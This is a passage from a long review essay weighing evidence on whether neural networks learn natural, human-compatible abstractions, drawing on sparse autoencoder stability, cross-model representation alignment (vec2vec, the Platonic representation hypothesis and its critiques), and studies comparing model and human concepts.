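In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random parameters. A language model then wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well it predicted which words activated that feature.

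In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, and they also did about as well on standard measures of reconstruction. This may be because text is already sparse. Most words are rare, and a random network may preserve the differences between them. A network can therefore have a feature that is easy to explain, such as one that responds only to "serendipitous", without having learned anything.

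In the trained networks, though, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as you'd expect if they stood for something more abstract, while in the random networks they stayed tied to one word or a few. So a good explanation of a feature isn't evidence that the network has learned a concept. It's more convincing if the feature responds to many different expressions of one idea. For chess, Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

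### Can sparse autoencoders be defended?

Defenders can fairly say that the instability depends on the autoencoder's design. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller dictionaries and the older L1 penalty, and found that over 90% of features recurred. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that autoencoders with that penalty agree more with each other.

Another reply is that each run finds a different part of one long list of features. The large number of sensible features with no match in another run fits this idea. But if the idea were right, the share of features found in only one run should keep falling towards zero as you add runs. The share fell slowly over nine runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

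Curved representations may explain some of the disagreement between runs. An autoencoder has to cover a circle with straight directions, and nothing determines where on the circle they should go. One run might put a direction at 10 degrees and another at 25, even though both have found the same circle. Paulo and Belrose mention this possibility, and the line-length study found a family of features spread along one curve. If this is common, runs could find the same shapes but produce different dictionaries, and counting matched features would understate how much structure the runs share.

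*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites two newer designs that try to fix these problems. Matryoshka autoencoders nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, which should stop specific features from absorbing general ones. Archetypal autoencoders, developed for vision models, build their directions from real activations to make them stable. The same paper cites Peng and colleagues, who recommend using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts and not to act on known ones. That seems sensible, but it doesn't make the features reproducible. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducibility either.

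None of this refutes the natural abstraction hypothesis. All the autoencoders in the seed experiment were trained on the same network, so the differences between their features come from the tool. But a list of autoencoder features isn't yet a list of the network's concepts, because another run with a different seed will produce a different list.

### How much has no name?

Features found without supervision still need labels, which come from people or from language models trained on what people write. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up to the line-length study, found features that track the position in a line. The automatic labels often missed the role of these features in counting, so someone who relied on the labels would have no reason to suspect that the model counts characters.

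One way to measure what's missing is reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce:

unexplained share = average |x − x̂|² / average |x − x̄|²

where x̄ is the average activation. If this is 0.1, the dictionary accounts for 90% of the variance (the amount by which activations differ from their average). That sounds nearly complete, but the 2026 study of Claude gives a reason to doubt that the rest is unimportant.

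The researchers asked how much of an activation they could rebuild as a sum of a few word vectors of the "Spanish" kind, typically about 25. After allowing for what random vectors would achieve, the answer was never more than 10% of the variance. Yet this small part did much of the work in tasks that required reasoning. In one test, the model had to infer an unstated concept to answer a question, such as which country a prompt was about. The researchers found the direction for that concept with an ordinary probe, and split it into the part made of word vectors and everything else. They then swapped one or the other for the corresponding part of a different concept:

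| What they swapped | Share of the probe's variance | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The part made of word vectors | Roughly 10–15% | 61% |
| Everything else | Roughly 85–90% | 28% |
| Everything else, with the word-vector part held fixed | Roughly 85–90% | 6% |

So the share of variance explained is a poor guide to importance. In principle, a dictionary could explain 90% of the variance and still leave out everything the model used to compute its answer.

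The rest of the activation is enough for a lot of ordinary language processing. When the researchers removed the ten strongest word vectors at each position, across a wide band of layers, the model's accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to near zero. But the model could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and pick answers out of a passage about as well as before.

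Excluding features that simply produce the next word, at most about 15% of autoencoder features lined up with the word vectors. The features that didn't line up included one for the loop variable in a countdown loop and another for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. People can understand both, though neither has a one-word name, so an unnamed feature isn't necessarily alien. Both are also poor candidates for natural abstractions, since they have more to do with how people format documents than with the world the documents describe.

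The method also misses ordinary concepts. It has no vector for "photosynthesis" because the model splits the word into several tokens, though the researchers built an extension that can handle longer words. A word's vector also may not match the model's own version of the concept. When the researchers swapped one country for another, the model's answers about capitals, languages and continents changed to match in 42 of 48 cases. When they swapped small numbers at normal strength, the answers changed to match in 0 of 48. Either the model works with small numbers somewhere else, or it represents them in a way that the vectors for the number words don't capture.

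It is encouraging that so much reasoning depends on concepts with ordinary names. But the method can only return words from the model's vocabulary, so a concept that no human has would appear, if at all, as a list of seemingly unrelated words. The researchers found lists they couldn't make sense of, and they don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or real content they failed to recognise.

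## Do independently trained networks learn the same structure?

Finding a gender direction in LLaMA-2 doesn't show that other networks have one, so testing convergence means comparing separately trained networks. You can't compare them coordinate by coordinate, because each network's coordinates are arbitrary. For example, word2vec's training depends only on dot products, which stay the same if you rotate all the vectors together. If you train it twice from different random starting values, the first coordinate of "king" in one run is unrelated to its first coordinate in the other, even if both runs learned the same relationships between words.

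### Comparing vectors with unrelated coordinates

One solution is to look for a rotation that lines up the two sets of vectors. Suppose two models have the vectors a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, … for the same list of items. You shift each set so that its average is zero, scale both to the same overall size, and choose the rotation R that minimises

Σ |R aᵢ − bᵢ|²

The remaining sum, known as the Procrustes distance, measures how much the two shapes differ. You can also let R be any matrix, so that it can stretch the vectors as well as rotate them. But a large matrix can fit a short list of items perfectly even if the models have nothing in common, so a fair test has to use items that weren't used in the fitting.

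Centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no fitting. For each model, you make a table of the dot products between all pairs of items, again after shifting the average to zero. Rotating a model's vectors doesn't change its table, so you can compare the two tables, K and L, cell by cell:

CKA = Σ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine similarity between the tables, treated as two long lists of numbers. It is 1 if they match apart from their scale.

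A more lenient measure compares only nearest neighbours. For each item, you list the k closest items in each model, count how many are on both lists, and divide by k. The score is the average over all items. If the models are unrelated, each neighbour on one list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the other, where n is the number of items, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1). With 1,000 items and k = 10, that is 10/999, or about 1%.

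These measures can disagree badly. In this invented example, each model places six items on a line:

| | Dog | Wolf | Car | Bus | Rose | Tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1. But dogs are closer to cars in one model and to roses in the other, and the CKA is only 0.25.

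### Translating without a dictionary

Early evidence of agreement came from word vectors. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013), Mikolov, Le and Sutskever trained vectors separately for several languages, then used a dictionary of known word pairs to fit a matrix that mapped one language's vectors to another's. To translate a word outside the dictionary, they multiplied its vector by the matrix and took the nearest word in the other language. The translations were accurate enough to be useful, and were better between English and Spanish than between English and Vietnamese.

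A matrix W also preserves parallelograms, because W(woman − man) = W(woman) − W(man). So if W maps the English words close to their Spanish translations, it also maps the English gender offset close to the Spanish one. For word vectors, this is fairly direct evidence that separate training runs produce matching directions.

In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Conneau and colleagues aligned the word vectors of two languages without a dictionary. They trained a matrix to map vectors from one language to the other, against a second network trained to distinguish the mapped vectors from real ones in the target language. When the second network could no longer tell them apart, they collected pairs of words that were each other's nearest neighbours and fitted a rotation to these pairs, using them as a provisional dictionary. This can only work if the two clouds of vectors have the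 same irregular shape, because every rotation would fit perfectly round clouds equally well.

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić found in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) that this method did much worse on languages with many word endings, such as Finnish. It also did much worse when the two sets of text covered different subjects or when the vectors came from different algorithms. The failure with different subjects is the most worrying for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it suggests that part of the agreement came from similar texts rather than from the world both languages describe.

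Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, applied the same idea to modern embedding models, which turn a whole passage of text into one vector. Their program, vec2vec, received a million vectors from each of two models, with no passage in common. It learned to translate between the models through a shared space, under these constraints:

- A second network can't tell translated vectors from real ones.
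- A vector that goes into the shared space and back comes out unchanged.
- So does a vector that goes to the other model and back.
- Translation preserves the dot products between passages.

The vec2vec method translates a passage's vector from one model into the vector space of another. In tests between models with different underlying designs, the nearest of 8,192 real vectors from the target model belonged to the same passage 82–100% of the time. Without translation, the figure was about zero.

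Three of the models use the BERT design, and for those the *untranslated* vectors already matched the right passage at least 99% of the time, probably because the models started from the same trained network. If so, they aren't independent, and their agreement is weak evidence of convergence.

The introduction to the vec2vec paper gives a best cosine similarity of 0.96, but the highest in its main table is 0.92. A high cosine similarity doesn't show much anyway. For one pair of models, vec2vec averaged 0.87 and found the right passage 93% of the time, while a rival method averaged 0.85 and almost never found it.

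vec2vec learned from passages of the kind found in Wikipedia, and it carried over well to most tests on tweets. On medical records, it found the right passage only 1–60% of the time between models with different designs. Translating into CLIP, a model trained on images together with their captions, it managed 35% at best. Jha and colleagues call the results a lower bound, since a better translator might do better, and that's fair. The method was fragile, so they had to train it from several starting points and keep the best. Still, two models trained on different data evidently give general English text such similar shapes that you can match them without a single example. It would be hard to explain that if each model had its own private way of organising meaning.

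### The Platonic representation hypothesis

All the models in those translations, apart from CLIP, learned from text alone. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the much bolder claim that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In their analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the networks recover the reality that casts them.

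For their main experiment, they took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and ran the images through vision models and the captions through language models. They then measured how closely each image's 10 nearest neighbours matched those of its caption. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. CLIP had the highest overlap, as you'd expect from its training on captions. But the scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, so an image and its caption shared, on average, fewer than two of their 10 neighbours. That is about 16 times the chance level. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

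*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike in which images they placed close together. *Agent Embeddings* (2018) reports that among small networks that balance a pole on a cart, the good ones had more similar representations than the bad ones, even though the good ones' actions differed.

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence:

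- Task generality: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options.
- Capacity: a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, so large networks should arrive at the same one.
- Simplicity bias: of all the ways to fit the data, training tends to find simple ones, and this tendency grows with size.

The capacity argument seems to conflict with Wentworth's reasoning, in which learners agree because limited memory forces them to drop the same details. If memory limits were the only cause of agreement, larger networks should agree less. The two accounts are compatible if simplicity bias makes large networks drop the same details even without tight memory limits, but then the argument depends mostly on that bias.

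"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also extends the PMI account of word vectors with a proof for an idealised world. In this world, each event produces one image and one caption, and no two events share either. A network learns to tell pairs of images that occur close together in time from random pairs, much as word2vec does with words. If it does this optimally, the dot product of two images' vectors equals their PMI plus a constant. Because images, events and captions correspond one to one, they all have the same PMI table, so a network trained on captions learns the same dot products as one trained on images.

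The proof depends on the one-to-one correspondence, which real images and captions don't have. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no photograph expresses. They expect the information that two kinds of data share to limit how closely the networks agree, and they found that longer captions increased agreement.

Images and text carry similar information about colour. One layout of colours was computed from how often pairs of colours occurred within four pixels of each other in a set of small photographs. Language models' vectors for colour words gave roughly the same layout. Colour is closer to what the hypothesis is about than most examples, but the comparison used only 20 colour words.

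### What survives better baselines and more data?

Two groups re-ran the vision and language experiment in 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more similar.

Wider models get higher CKA scores even when their vectors are pure noise. For two sets of random vectors with d numbers each, the score is roughly d/(n + d), where n is the number of items. With 1,024 items, two unrelated models would score about 0.5 if their vectors had 1,024 numbers each, and about 0.8 if they had 4,096. Taking the best score over all pairs of layers also favors deeper models, because they have more pairs that could match by chance.

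To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that each image had the wrong one, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times gave a threshold τ that unrelated data exceed only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the original score s is below τ. An original score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, for example.

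They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85, because the chance level of that measure doesn't depend on the width of the vectors.

Gröger and colleagues say that the global trend "largely disappears", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows, since the correlations of 0.39 and 0.45 aren't zero. They also found that models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours were. They proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis instead, that networks converge on which items are near each other. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the idealised proof implies matching distances. The agreement that survives is therefore weaker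 than the theory predicts.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether vision and language models still pick the same neighbours when there are more images to choose from. With only 1,024 images, a picture of a car may have few other vehicles nearby, so both models pick the same ones. With millions, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices are both sensible but no longer match.

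For one vision model and one language model, the overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The overlap expected by chance also fell, to less than one in a million, so the models still agree far more than unrelated ones would. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35–0.62 after the same increase in items, so the drop reflects a real difference between images and text, not just a harder test.

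The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at one hundredth of the collection, which means comparing lists of 150,000 neighbours in a collection of 15 million. The original test used the same proportion, with 10 neighbours out of 1,024. So the agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local is local only in a small sample. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that their result leaves open how to interpret strong local agreement alongside weak global similarity. Koepke and colleagues plausibly answer that both measures detect the same rough division into categories.

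They also used 55 language models to check whether the trend had continued. It partly continued when they ranked newer models by how well the models predict text, but it levelled off when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge. The line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than guessing the newer models' average overlap for each one.

To test whether captions leave too much out, Koepke and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into classes. Agreement between vision and language models rose with description length but stopped rising at 100–250 words. It reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, which depends mostly on the broadest patterns. It reached only 51–58% when measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA),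 which ranks all the distances between items in each model and correlates the rankings. The RSA score was 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest patterns in each model and fell to 0.55 when they added the rest.

Vision and language models do share some finer detail, however, such as what makes one dog like another. Within a single class of photographs, the RSA score reached 77–85% of the level for vision models. Koepke and colleagues are right that the evidence doesn't show full convergence, but "coarse" may understate what the models share.

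Some critics accept the measurements showing that networks share structure, but deny that this agreement alone shows the networks have found the structure of the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the probabilities of events aren't a representation, so representations can't converge to them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that agreement between models might partly reflect spurious correlations.

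### Do individual features match?

All the measures so far compare how models arrange photographs, words or passages, but finding out whether two networks have the same concepts requires matching their parts. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) matched neurons across separately trained image networks one to one, one to many, and in groups. According to *Agent Embeddings*, simple edge detectors appeared reliably, but more meaningful features sometimes differed. The opposite result would better support the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is mainly about high-level concepts.

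*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting values. Across 100 million tokens, only 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as neurons in the other versions. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, and some had a recognisable function, such as switching off an attention head or making the next-word prediction more or less certain.

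A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that the share of universal neurons rose during training, from under 5% to nearly 6%. It also reports that removing these neurons disrupted the models' predictions, while removing all the others made little difference. If that holds up, the universal neurons matter far more than their number suggests. But the others make up some 94% of a network's neurons, so the result is surprising and needs independent confirmation.

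Two networks could also share every concept without sharing a single neuron, if each stores concepts as directions across many neurons. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared autoencoder features instead of neurons. It paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other that was most often active on the same words, then checked whether the paired features were arranged the same way in both models.

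In the middle layers of two Gemma models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 9 billion, they got these scores:

| Measure | Matched features | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| RSA | 0.195 | 0.0004 |

SVCCA takes the strongest patterns in each set of features and finds the combinations that correlate best, so it ignores differences in how far the two sets stretch in each direction. RSA requires the distances to match. The features therefore vary together in similar ways, but the distances between them agree only weakly.

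Some groups of features matched well. In two small Pythia models, the SVCCA score was 0.83 for features about emotions and 0.72 for features about countries, compared with about 0.15 for shuffled pairs. But in the Gemma models compared by topic, the score for countries was only 0.39, which wasn't clearly better than shuffling.

These scores typically cover only about 20% of the feature pairs. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation and spaces, pairs whose top words had nothing in common, and features that several others had matched. This filtering is reasonable for testing whether some features match, but not for estimating how many do. The models compared were also closely related and split text into tokens the same way. The unmatched features aren't strong evidence that the models learned different concepts, because even autoencoders trained on the same network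 differ in the features they find.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, avoided these problems by studying networks small enough to understand completely. They trained the networks on group composition, which means combining two operations, such as two ways of shuffling cards, into the single operation that has the same effect. For any finite group, there is a known, finite list of basic ways to represent these operations as matrices. The networks consistently solved the task with representations from this list, but which ones each network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

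For example, a network can add hours on a 12-hour clock by placing hour h at 30 × h degrees and adding angles, as Mistral 7B does with months. It can also use 150 × h degrees, which also gives twelve different angles and works equally well. The nearest neighbours of 12 o'clock are 11 and 1 in the 30-degree version, but 5 and 7 in the 150-degree version. Comparing a network of each kind would give exactly zero for both the overlap of the two nearest neighbours and the CKA, although both networks use the same method.

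This fits the "useful" version of the hypothesis, which holds that there is a limited set of good abstractions, and counts against the "unique" version. It also supports the idea that good abstractions are discrete, since the networks' solutions came from a list rather than a continuum. But the task is pure mathematics, and its symmetry gives it several equally good solutions. There may be fewer equally good ways to represent physical objects such as trees and gears.

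### Which kind of agreement does the hypothesis need?

The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't require networks to share a global geometry. Huh and colleagues defend their neighbour measure by saying that it may not matter exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. The hypothesis doesn't require shared neighbourhoods either, because two learners can have the same concepts but weight them differently. Suppose two learners both track a gear's speed and temperature, but the second gives temperature ten times as much weight. Gear P has a speed of 0 and a temperature of 0, gear Q has 3 and 0, and gear R has 0 and 1. For the first learner, P's nearest neighbour is R, at a distance of 1. For the second, R is at a distance of 10, so P's nearest neighbour is Q, at a distance of 3.

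Two learners can also share the same geometry without learning the same variables. If one tracks speed and temperature, another could track two blends of them that amount to a rotation of the original pair. All the distances between items would be the same, so the two would match perfectly on every measure described here for comparing how models arrange items. The hypothesis rules out such blends, but these measures can't test for them because they ignore rotation.

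For the hypothesis to hold, two networks must share individual features, or it must at least be possible to recover each network's concepts from the other's, as the theorem about natural latents requires. Similar geometry is still useful evidence, because it makes such a translation more likely to exist and easier to find. But the direct evidence about features is the most limited, and comes from a small share of neurons, a filtered set of autoencoder features from closely related models, and a mathematical task on which networks learned different solutions from the same list.

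The fourth step in the argument from king and queen was that independently trained networks learn the same directions. This largely holds for word vectors from similar languages and similar texts, because a single matrix maps one set of offsets to the other. For language models, the success of vec2vec makes it likely that much of their structure can be translated from one model to another, but nobody has shown that most of their individual directions match. Between vision and language, the evidence supports shared categories and some shared detail, but falls well short of showing a common representation. Many of these networks also learned from overlapping collections of internet data, so any agreement between them may come from that overlap rather than from the world.

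## Does the structure match human concepts?

Two networks could learn identical concepts that no person would recognise. The human-compatibility claim therefore needs its own evidence, from experiments that compare models with people.

### Analogies

Tests of word-vector arithmetic usually compare its answers with an answer key, but *Parallelograms revisited* (Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, 2020) compared them with the answers people give.

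Nearly 500 people completed analogies such as "answer is to riddle as key is to what?", with about 30 answers to each question. On average, only about half of the people answering a question gave its most common answer. The researchers then ranked the whole vocabulary by the parallelogram rule and by closeness to the third word alone ("key" here). When the two methods ranked a human answer differently, closeness to the third word ranked it higher 54% of the time with word2vec and 57% with GloVe. The parallelogram rule did slightly better on the most popular answers, but that could be chance.

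People may have taken a shortcut, since thinking of a related word is easier than matching a relation. So in a second experiment, 665 people rated how similar the relations in two word pairs were, from 1 to 7. Kitten and cat, for example, have much the same relation as chick and chicken. The ratings covered 6,200 comparisons across ten types of relation, and the researchers checked whether the ratings rose and fell with the cosine between the two pairs' offsets.

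The cosine did best on pairs such as farmer and tractor, where someone uses a tool. It failed completely on three types of relation: near-synonyms (car and auto), contrasts (old and young), and things paired with a quality they lack (harmony and discordant). Disagreement among the raters didn't explain the differences between types. The failure on synonyms makes sense because two words with the same meaning should have almost no offset between them, and the direction of a tiny offset is mostly noise. Using the distance between offsets instead of the angle helped with the other two types, but no single measure worked for every type of relation.

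Some human judgements can't be explained by any measure of distance, because distance is the same in both directions. If people judged similarity by distance, the order in which they saw two relations wouldn't matter. Peterson and colleagues showed 500 comparisons in both orders and found 75 significant differences, where chance alone would produce about 25. People who saw "angry : smile" and then "exhausted : run" rated their similarity 4.76 on average, compared with 2.36 for people who saw them in the opposite order. The likely reason is that "angry : smile" suggests something an angry person doesn't want to do, which also fits exhausted people and running. People who start with "exhausted : run" may instead think of running as making people exhausted, a relation that doesn't fit "angry : smile", since smiling doesn't make people angry.

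Distances also obey the triangle inequality: going from x to z directly can't be longer than going through y. If similarity s falls off with distance d as s = e^(−d), a standard assumption in psychology, the inequality becomes

s(x, z) ≥ s(x, y) × s(y, z)

So if relations x and y have a similarity of 0.8, and so do y and z, then x and z must have a similarity of at least 0.64. But the relation between nurse and patient is like that between mother and baby, which is like that between frog and tadpole, while nurse and patient are nothing like frog and tadpole. Of 12 sets of this kind written to try to break the rule, 9 clearly did.

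Both results rule out any account in which each pair of words has one fixed offset, however good the vectors are. They are weaker evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Mother and baby have at least two relations, caregiver to dependant and parent to offspring, and people seem to use whichever one the other pair brings to mind. We would expect this if relations are discrete concepts and context determines which one people use. A language model could do the same because its vectors depend on context, a possibility Peterson and colleagues leave open.

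### Single properties

Dolphins and alligators are about the same size, but one is much more dangerous than the other. A single number for how similar two words are can't express both facts. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, therefore measured one property at a time, using GloVe vectors:

1. Choose three words for each end of a scale, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny".
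2. Subtract each word at one end from each word at the other, and average the nine offsets to get a direction for size.
3. Take the dot product of each animal's vector with that direction.
4. Compare the resulting order with ratings from 25 people.

They did this for 52 combinations of a category and a property. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.47, but the results varied widely. Ranking first names by gender gave 0.94. Ranking cities by cost gave −0.15, and ranking professions by whether people do them indoors or outdoors gave −0.12, so neither matched the human ratings.

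Disagreement among the raters explains little of the shortfall. The researchers split the raters for each combination into two halves and correlated the halves' average ratings. This gives a noise ceiling, an estimate of how well a perfect model could do given the noise in the human data. The typical correlation between halves was 0.94. After correcting for this noise, the word vectors accounted for about 27% of the variation that a perfect model could have explained.

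Word vectors captured gender and danger in every category the researchers tried, but captured intelligence only in some. Gender, the property behind the king and queen example, is therefore one of the best cases, and anyone who generalises from it will overestimate how well word vectors capture other properties. The median correlation dropped to 0.06 when the researchers used words for only one end of the scale, either "large" and its synonyms or "small" and its synonyms.

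An earlier version of the study, *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), also reports how well the nine offsets for a property agree. The average cosine between an offset and the mean of the other eight was 0.53, compared with about 0.10 for offsets from a different property. Part of that agreement is automatic, because offsets such as "large − small" and "large − tiny" share a word.

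Models that learn only from text may be particularly weak on physical properties. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 concepts. The models matched the ratings for features that don't depend on the senses or on movement, but not for those that do. Models with visual training did better on the features related to vision. This is consistent with the hypothesis, since a learner can't form abstractions about things it has no data on. But it means that text-only models match people least well on the physical features of concepts, where the case for natural abstractions is strongest.

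### Which one doesn't belong?

Choosing the properties in advance limits what a study can find. The odd-one-out task avoids this by showing people photographs of three objects and asking them to pick the one least like the other two. The third object provides the context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, they might instead pair the milk with the wine, because both are drinks.

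The main collection, THINGS, covers 1,854 objects. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), it contains 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people. The objects form about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, so researchers use the judgements to fit a vector for each object, then use the vectors to predict the remaining judgements.

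Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from language models and fitted vectors to them. The vectors had 66 dimensions that people could interpret, and the objects formed clusters similar to those in human data. Xinhua (2025), the Chinese news agency, reports that models trained on images as well as text made choices closer to people's. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts have fundamental similarities to human ones but aren't identical.

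Random guessing gets a third of the choices right, and because people disagree, even an ideal predictor would get only about two thirds. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts this ceiling at 67.67%, and the representations it derived from language models stayed below it. An accuracy of 60% would therefore be most of the way from chance to the ceiling.

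A match on this task doesn't guarantee a match on others. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) measured conceptual structure in several ways, including odd-one-out choices and lists of features. People's answers gave much the same structure each time, but a language model's answers depended more on the task. Distances based on the model's feature lists accounted for 89% of the variance in distances based on people's similarity ratings, while those based on its odd-one-out choices accounted for 69%. The models of 2023 are old now, but the warning still applies to studies that use only one task.

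### Where vision models differ from people

The odd-one-out scores combine easy and hard distinctions, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) separated in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They collected choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet: three objects from broadly different categories, three from the same category, and two from one category with one from another.

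To measure how well people agree, they compared each person's answer with the majority answer of everyone else who saw the same triplet. A model can beat this human score, because it competes against individuals who sometimes give unusual answers. The table also shows results after the researchers retrained the networks to imitate human judgements:

| Kind of triplet | Agreement among people | Networks before retraining | Networks after retraining |
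|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Within one category | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Category boundary | 89% | 70–94% | Up to 93% |

The networks separated categories well but represented the relationships between them poorly. The lowest score, 36%, was barely better than guessing and came from a network trained to sort photographs into classes. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. This is unsurprising, since its training rewards it for distinguishing a lizard from a fern but not for placing the lizard closer to a fish than to the fern.

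Google's general-purpose models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same as the better vision networks or slightly higher. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

The retraining is the part most relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Muttenthaler and colleagues first fitted a matrix and a shift to one network's vectors, x′ = Wx + b, so that the new vectors x′ predicted human choices in THINGS. The new vectors predicted 61.7% of the choices, against a ceiling of 66.67%. A matrix can't add information about a picture that the original vector lacks, so the network must already have represented much of what people use, but weighted it differently. Similarly, two learners could both track a gear's speed and temperature but give them different weights.

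*Human alignment of neural network representations* found that a matrix fitted in this way also improved agreement on objects that weren't used to fit it and on two other sets of human judgements, which suggests that it hadn't merely memorised the human answers. The paper also found that networks easily captured concepts related to food and animals but did poorly on objects related to sport or royalty. The hypothesis would predict this pattern, because animals are natural kinds and royalty is a human institution.

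The researchers then used the adjusted network to label a much larger set of images, and trained other networks to reproduce its judgements. Those networks became more like each other and more like people. Their accuracy on ordinary tasks also improved. It rose in 32 of 40 cases when they had to recognise a class from a single labelled example, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of deliberately difficult photographs.

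The human way of grouping things helps a machine learn new categories from very little data, so it isn't arbitrary. This is good evidence for the "useful" version of the hypothesis. But the networks needed retraining on millions of human-like judgements to learn that grouping. If ordinary training reliably led to the same hierarchy of concepts, the retraining would have added much less.

### Is a penguin less of a bird?

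People treat category membership as a matter of degree. A robin is a typical bird and a penguin isn't, although both are birds. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models reflect these judgements in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They digitised data from classic 1970s psychology studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared it with the vectors in more than 40 models.

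To compare the categories themselves, they used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide each model's vectors into as many groups as people had used. They scored the overlap with the human categories on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models averaged about 0.45 using their fixed word vectors and about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, and word2vec and GloVe scored close to much larger and newer models. In one model they followed through training, most of this agreement appeared early, much as word2vec learns broad topics first.

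The models captured typicality less well. If a model's geometry reflects typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most text-generating models. The layers that separated categories best did worse on typicality than the fixed word vectors did.

This test is fairly crude because it relies on a single measure of overall closeness. Grand and colleagues showed that word vectors can contain a property that overall closeness hides, so a model might represent typicality along some other direction. Still, the most obvious measure of how central an item is to its category doesn't match the human one.

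Shani and colleagues also argue that models and people make different trade-offs between simplicity and detail. They score a set of categories by

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to its category's centre)

I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. For example, it is 1 bit for eight items in two groups of four, and 2 bits for the same items in four groups of two. Lower scores are better because they mean few distinctions and tight groups. The models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. The researchers conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these support flexible reasoning.

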